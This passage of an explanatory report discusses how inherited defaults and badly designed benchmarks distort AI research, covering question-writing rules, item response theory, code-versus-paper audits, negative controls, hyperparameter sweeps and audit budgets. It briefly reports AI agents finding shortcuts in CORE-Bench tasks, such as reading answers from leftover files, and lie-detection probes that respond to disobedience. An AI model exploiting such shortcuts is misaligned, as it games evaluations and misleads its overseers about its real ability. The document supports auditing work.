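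Educators have published detailed checklists for writing questions that would have helped with the shortcuts. They include rules for distractors, the wrong options meant to tempt people who don't know the answer. A distractor should be clearly wrong but hard to rule out without the relevant knowledge. TruthfulQA's paraphrased options break this rule because test-takers can rule them out by comparing them with each other. Balepur and colleagues also advise writing correct and wrong answers in the same way, with the same author and sources, which would have avoided the difference in style between HellaSwag's correct and wrong answers.

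Rules for writing multiple-choice questions are easy to adopt. When O'Brien and colleagues needed 1,000 new biology questions, they had a language model write them and told it to keep the options similar in length and avoid making the correct one the longest. Checking questions against the rules can also be partly automated. Balepur and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model check a faulty MMLU question against an educators' checklist, and it identified the rules that the question broke. They warn that language models are unreliable judges, so people should stay involved.

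*BenchMarker* tested ten models and found that they were less accurate on questions that broke at least two writing rules, and more accurate on questions that had leaked onto the web. It calls writing errors the most urgent flaw to fix because they are common and lower scores. A benchmark with many badly written questions can therefore underestimate what a model knows, which is more worrying than overestimating it when the test is for dangerous knowledge.

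Test designers also use statistics to find bad questions after an exam. Item response theory estimates the skill of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In a common version,

P(correct) = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's skill, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. The function σ is the one in the Bradley–Terry model, so the formula treats an exam as a series of contests between test-takers and questions.

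*a* reveals faults that a success rate would miss. Suppose only one model out of 20 gets a question right. The question is probably just hard if that model is the best of the 20, but the answer key may be wrong if it is the worst. The success rate is 5% in both cases, but *a* is positive in the first and negative in the second. Exam boards can estimate *a* from the results of thousands of students. A new benchmark may have results from only a few dozen models, many of them closely related, so its estimates will be less certain.

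Statistics of this kind can't correct a mismatch between a test's format and its purpose. Balepur and colleagues recommend multiple choice mainly for checking whether a model can recognise a correct answer or understand a text. For other skills, they suggest two formats that schools also use. In one, the model gives a short answer without seeing any options. In the other, it chooses an option and explains why, which can expose a lucky guess. Both take more work to mark, and for the second, graders would have to decide what counts as a good explanation. But schools accept similar extra work when the result matters enough. France, for example, uses long essays in its school-leaving exam, the baccalauréat.

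## How the mismatches were found and what an audit would check

Nobody published an account of the shortcuts in multiple-choice TruthfulQA until four years after its release, although a researcher could have looked for them on the first day. For each of the eight cases, the table gives the time from the first prominent use in AI research to the first clear published demonstration of a mismatch.

| Case | Origin | Carrier | What exposed the mismatch | Years |
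|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's clip range and λ | Simulated robots, 2015–2017 | OpenAI's 2019 code, then TRL | Ablation | 5 (2019–2024) |
| Loss averaged over each response | Pretraining code (conjecture) | Open training libraries | Comparing code with the formula | At least 1 (2024–2025) |
| Bradley–Terry scores | Chess and food tasting, 1929–1952 | Published formula | Mathematical proof | 6 (2017–2023) |
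| Base model of a reward model | Convenience | Pretrained models | Swapping the base model | 7 (2019–2026) |
| Toxicity score | Comment moderation, 2017 | RealToxicityPrompts, HELM | Human ratings, then re-scoring | 1 and 3 (2020–2021, 2020–2023) |
| Word list | Search suggestions, 2012 | C4, RedPajama-V2 | Comparing data with and without the filter | 2 (2019–2021) |
| Lie-detection probes | Network analysis, 2016 | Reused statements and instructions | Controlled test prompts | 3 (2023–2026) |
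| Exam formats | School tests, 1914 | MMLU and its successors | Hiding the question | 4 for TruthfulQA, 1 for WMDP |

These intervals probably understate the usual delay, because they leave out defaults that nobody has questioned yet. Researchers could have run most of these tests when they adopted the defaults. The tests need very different amounts of computation, so an audit can sensibly start with those that need none.

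### Checks that need only papers and code

A provenance record lists every setting in a project, along with its value, who first chose it and why, and any test of it in the present use. To build one, a team prints the full configuration of a run, including values the library filled in, and traces each value back through code history and appendix tables. If the team can't find where a value came from, it marks the origin as "unknown". At ten minutes per setting, a configuration with 60 settings would take ten hours. Such a record would have shown users of TRL's old KL target that OpenAI chose it for 24-token continuations.

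*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives a template for part of such a record, a short file kept with every saved model and every reported number. Its fields include library versions, random seeds and the way the code averages the loss, and each guards against a failure described in the book. One failure involved a method for speeding up text generation, in which a small component guesses the next tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The acceptance rate fell from about 28% to 0.05% on a later version of the software, with no error message. Verma could not isolate the cause because some of the original launch options were lost.

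Verma's template has fields for values but none for the reasons behind them. It would have recorded a clip range of 0.2 but not that the number came from simulated robots. Even a full record of where settings came from leaves out choices that nobody recognises as settings, such as an averaging step inside a loss function.

Comparing code with the published formula can catch mismatches between the two. The auditor finds the line of code for each term in the formula, lists anything that appears in only one of them, and then works through a small example by hand. For a loss function, two wrong answers of different lengths are enough to show whether the code weights their tokens as the formula does. This takes an expert hours or days, and it would have caught the averaging in the five PPO libraries. But it can't catch a flaw that the formula and the code share. GRPO's published formula includes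 the division by response length, so code that follows it would pass the check.

Language models can now do much of the work of comparing a paper with its code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) contains 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code, collected from GitHub issues and reproduction studies, and 543 more created by a language model. Nearly a quarter of the real discrepancies concerned the loss function. The best of the 22 models tested found 46.7% of the real ones.

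*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did better on the same data by dividing the work among several agents. Some start from the paper and look for the matching code, while others start from the code and look for the matching text. With GPT-5.4, this system found 80.4% of the real discrepancies, and 93.7% of the discrepancies it reported were real. A single agent using the same model found 58.7% of the real discrepancies. The system used only about 7% more tokens than the single agent. On 20 recent conference papers, it reported 45 valid discrepancies and three invalid ones.

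But both projects would miss many inherited defaults. Baumgärtner and Gurevych don't count a mismatched default hyperparameter as a discrepancy if users can set the paper's value themselves. That rule is fair for judging a paper, but anyone who runs the code unchanged still gets the default. Dude discards code that seems peripheral to a paper's contribution, such as Liu and colleagues' example of an 8-bit number format in a paper about attention. The BF16 number format would have looked just as peripheral in a paper about reinforcement learning, yet it made training collapse.

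### Checks on existing models and data

Re-scoring the same texts can show that a scoring tool has changed without notice. Before the first experiment, a team saves a sample of texts with their scores and the date, then scores them again each time it uses the tool. If the scores have changed, the team re-scores everything it wants to compare, old and new, in one session. With a service as fast as Perspective, scoring 1,000 texts takes about two minutes. This check would have revealed the unannounced retraining that changed HELM's rankings. It would miss a constant error, such as a classifier always overrating sentences that contain the word "gay", because the scores would stay the same, so finding that kind of error takes human labels.

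In a negative control, the auditor removes the information that a sound method needs and checks that performance falls to chance. For a multiple-choice benchmark, this means hiding the question. The auditor should decide in advance what counts as failure. On 1,000 four-option questions, random guessing gives 25% with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a score above 28% suggests a shortcut. The models that answered WMDP's biology questions without seeing them scored at least 50%. The control requires one extra evaluation, with shorter prompts than usual.

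Each negative control tests for only one kind of shortcut. For example, hiding the question can't show that a lie-detection probe responds to disobedience, because detecting this requires prompts in which truth and obedience conflict. A failed control also needs interpretation, since knowing the subject can help a model guess.

Few benchmark developers report enough evidence for readers to judge such problems. Bean and colleagues selected their 445 benchmarks from 46,114 conference papers and had 29 reviewers code them. About 53% of the benchmark papers presented evidence of construct validity, 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, and agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review is good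 evidence that a fairly small team can audit a whole field's documentation, but reading papers does not reveal shortcuts in individual questions.

Reading the logs of capable models can reveal flaws in a benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce published results from the original code and data. Once the best agents were solving nearly all the tasks, the researchers searched the agents' logs, partly with language models. They found 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file left over from an earlier run. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into these flaws. A benchmark that passes an audit may therefore need another when models improve.

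### Reproducing results and swapping components

To check a reproduction against logged reference values, the auditor first runs the original program for a few steps and saves its inputs, responses, rewards and update statistics. The new program then processes the same inputs, and the auditor compares its values with the saved ones in order until they differ. The first difference shows where to look for the cause. Two epochs of training were enough to reveal the difference between the two versions of Adam. The auditor needs access to the original software and sometimes to its hardware, which can be harder to get than computing time. The method does not detect badly chosen settings in the original, because a faithful copy reproduces them.

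AI agents have made it much easier to reproduce results when authors release their code and data. On a corrected version of CORE-Bench with 39 tasks, the best agent solved all of them and the next four each solved 97.4%. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) notes that these tasks are relatively easy because the benchmark draws on a source that favours projects already known to be reproducible. Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment with 20 machine learning and social science papers. People working with an agent finished in less than half the time of those working alone, a fifth of whom ran out of time.

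Agents do much worse when they have to fill gaps. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with the target result and computing budget for each paper fixed in advance.

| What the authors released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The four models did not include the strongest available, so these rates probably understate what agents could do in late 2026. The agents' most common error, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Logged reference values would make that check easier. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so few failed for lack of computation.

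Other teams are training agents for this work. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to direct GPT-5.5 in recreating figures from papers. The trained model outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from fields it had not trained on. Falck and colleagues observe that replication usually reveals details a paper left unspecified. These details matter to an audit because a library's default often fills the gap.

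In a larger test in July and August 2026, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from one conference in 19 days, according to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single agent's verdict is weak evidence. The organisers offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 people who joined and asked for it, or $15,000 at most, according to Hugging Face's page *Reproducing ICML 2026*.

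When a reproduction succeeds, the auditor can then train two versions that differ in only one component, using the same data, code and settings, and compare them at the same checkpoints. Each alternative component requires one extra training run. Christian and colleagues used this method to separate the base model's influence on a reward model from other explanations. The method can't separate the effects of properties that change together. For instance, a different base model usually also has a different vocabulary and a slightly different size.

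### What large sweeps of settings found

A sensitivity sweep goes further than an ablation by trying a range of values for one or more settings. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) ran one of the largest sweeps. They turned more than 50 choices found in PPO and similar algorithms into options in a single program, then trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks.

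The researchers could not pick every option at random, because one bad value can stop an agent from learning. If each of 50 options had a 5% chance of getting such a value, only about 8% of agents would avoid them all. Changing one option at a time could also mislead, since the best value of one may depend on another. They therefore divided the options into eight groups, putting together those they expected to interact, and randomly varied one group at a time while keeping the other options at values that worked. The learning rate was in every group. For each value of an option, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly what a developer could expect from the best of 20 random combinations.

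Clip ranges of 0.2 and 0.3 worked reasonably well on all five tasks, although 0.1 or 0.5 did better on some. Clipping the value function made results worse at every threshold tested. Papers rarely mention the starting weights in the policy's last layer, but making them smaller was one of the most influential choices and improved performance on a simulated humanoid by 66%.

TRL still had the value clip switched on by default six years later. The clip came from the same kind of robot work that the sweep tested, and the sweep removed much of the original reason to use it, though a result from robots does not prove that the clip harms language models.

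In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn from recorded data instead of live trial and error. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly one million GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). In 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, the score varied more between settings than between random seeds. Running an untested default with more seeds may therefore only measure a poor configuration more precisely. On robot and navigation tasks, most of the improvement from tuning came within the first 25 to 50 combinations of settings.

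They also used old sweeps to build better defaults. For each algorithm, they took the best 10% of runs on other tasks and used the median value of each setting. They tested the results on 25 tasks that had played no part in choosing the values. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 matches the policy that produced the data, the average scores (leaving out the highest and lowest quarters) were:

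| Settings | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing library defaults | 0.47 |
| New defaults from other tasks | 0.70 |
| Full tuning on each task | 0.93 |

The new defaults gave half the benefit of full tuning without any tuning runs on the new task. The library's existing defaults were sometimes worse than values drawn at random from the search range. Depending on the algorithm, 33% to 63% of the existing defaults fell within the range that worked well on a new task, compared with 52% to 63% of the random values. These were small policies for robots and games, so the scores are weak evidence about language models, but a language-model team could pool its own past sweeps in the same way.

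### A budget for ten settings

Suppose a team wants to test three values for each of ten settings. If it starts from a baseline and changes one setting at a time, it needs one baseline run and two more for each setting, or 21 in total. Testing every combination takes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, runs.

One of Verma's reference runs trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO for about 300 steps, which took about 28 hours on one H100 data-centre processor. Salunkhe and colleagues price an H100-hour at $2, so the run would cost about $56.

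| Design | Runs | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting at a time | 21 | 588 | $1,176 |
| Random combinations | 50 | 1,400 | $2,800 |
| Every change to one or two settings | 201 | 5,628 | $11,256 |
| All combinations | 59,049 | 1,653,372 | $3.3 million |

The full design would occupy one processor for nearly 190 years. These figures are for a single seed, so three seeds would triple them, and Verma advises adding 20% to 30% for failed runs. If each run took the 10,000 to 100,000 hours that Lambert reports for large ablations, even the cheapest design would cost between $420,000 and $4.2 million at the same price.

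The 21-run design never changes two settings together, so it can't detect an interaction. This invented example shows the danger, with scores on some test:

| | Upper clip limit 0.2 | Upper clip limit 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 gradient steps per batch | 50 (baseline) | 50 |
| 16 gradient steps per batch | 48 | 56 |

Raising the clip limit alone doesn't change the score, and taking more gradient steps alone worsens it. A team that tested one setting at a time would keep the baseline and miss the six-point gain from changing both. The example is modelled on the two studies of clipping in language models, which used these numbers of gradient steps.

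Fifty random combinations are a reasonable compromise. Each value of a setting appears in about 17 runs, and each pair of values from two settings appears in five or six, which is enough to notice a large interaction but not to measure a small one. The team should first exclude values that are likely to ruin a run, for the reason Andrychowicz and colleagues found.

### Choosing what to test first

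No team can afford to re-test every default, given what the tests cost. Shared defaults do help make results comparable, but this only requires everyone to use the same value, which can be one that someone has tested. A team can also report its result under both the old default and a better value, which takes one extra run and keeps the result comparable with earlier papers.

Comparing methods under the same default can still be unfair, because the default may suit one method better than another. When Omi and colleagues tuned their algorithms instead of using published or recommended settings, IQL overtook BCQ on the 49 datasets they had in common.

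A team can't test every setting, so it has to choose which to test first. One simple approach is to rate each setting from 1 to 3 on how clearly an assumption behind it no longer holds, how much a wrong value would matter, and how much effort the first useful test would take. The priority is the first rating times the second, divided by the third. The ratings below are illustrative judgments for a team that trains language models with PPO.

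| Setting | Broken assumption | Consequence | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the loss over responses of mixed length | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Value clip of 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| KL target of 6 nats for 500-token answers | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Clip range of 0.2 with two gradient steps per batch | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Random seed of 42 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The consequence rating should reflect the decision that depends on the setting. A poor learning rate may lower a benchmark score by a few points, but a lie detector with a badly chosen cutoff may let a dangerous response through, so the cutoff deserves a 3 even if its numerical effect looks small.

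Teams should not copy such a ranking from another project, because it would be another inherited default. Omi and colleagues found that one to three settings usually accounted for most of an algorithm's sensitivity, but which ones often differed between datasets. On robot and navigation tasks, the discount factor mattered most overall for one algorithm and network width for another, so a team that tuned only the learning rate would have missed both. A small random sweep on the team's own task is a safer guide.

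### An audit sheet for one setting

The value clip is a good subject for a trial audit because its first check costs almost nothing. A one-page sheet for it could look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the setting, and what is its value? | Limit on how far a value prediction can move within one round of PPO, set to 0.2 |
| Who chose it, and for what? | OpenAI's PPO developers, for games and simulated robots; reason unknown |
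| How did it get here? | Through OpenAI's code for language models, then TRL |
| Does the code match the published formula? | No, the 2017 paper has no such limit |
| What did the original choice assume? | Probably rewards on a scale where 0.2 is a moderate change |
| Does that hold here? | Unknown; compare 0.2 with the spread of the reward model's scores |
| What have earlier tests found? | Harmful at every threshold on robot tasks; no meaningful difference on language models when switched off together with the main clip |
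| Which settings might it interact with? | Learning rate, passes over each batch, reward scaling |
| What is the cheapest useful check? | Log the share of predictions that reach the limit during an ordinary run |
| What is the full test? | Three seeds with the limit and three without |
| What result would settle it? | Remove the limit if reward at equal KL is no worse without it |
| Who decides, and when is the next review? | A named engineer; review when the reward model or response length changes |

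If almost no predictions reach the limit, the team can stop there and record that the setting is inactive. Otherwise, the six runs of the full test would cost about $340 at the earlier price, or somewhat more because PPO also trains a value function. Before the test, the team should write down which result would decide whether to keep the limit, so that nobody can choose a rule afterwards that favours the familiar value. Here the rule favours removing the limit, because neither the published formula nor the earlier tests give a reason to keep it.

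An audit of a benchmark would need some different items. Bean and colleagues' checklist has useful ones, such as whether the benchmark adapts an earlier dataset, what that dataset's known limitations are, and how scores on the new and old versions compare.

### Credit and access

Filling in such a sheet might take an hour or two, but it does not produce a paper. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers have the technical ability to build and maintain their own measurement tools but do not because their field places little value on such work. The same incentive affects settings, since a researcher can publish a new algorithm but usually cannot publish a confirmation that an old default still works.

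Some conferences have begun to recognize work that checks earlier research. *Position* (2025) argues that machine learning conferences should have a track for refutations and critiques, partly because flawed papers that win recognition waste the time of researchers who build on them. In 2026 NeurIPS invited papers on reproducibility, including rigorous confirmation of earlier results and AI tools for replicating research. This gives researchers credit for a finished study of a published claim, but it does little for engineers who keep provenance records up to date. Their employers would have to treat that work as part of the job.

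Outside researchers can audit only the settings they can see. In late 2026 some outside evaluators had access at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is unclear whether that access included training settings.

Evaluators with access only to a finished model could run negative controls but not most of the other checks. To trace a setting or compare code with a formula, they would need to read the training code and its history. To reproduce a result, they would also need logged values from a small reference run, which a developer could share without handing over its main model. Sweeps and component swaps would require computing time from the developer, so an outside evaluator would have even more reason than an internal team to rank the settings before testing them.
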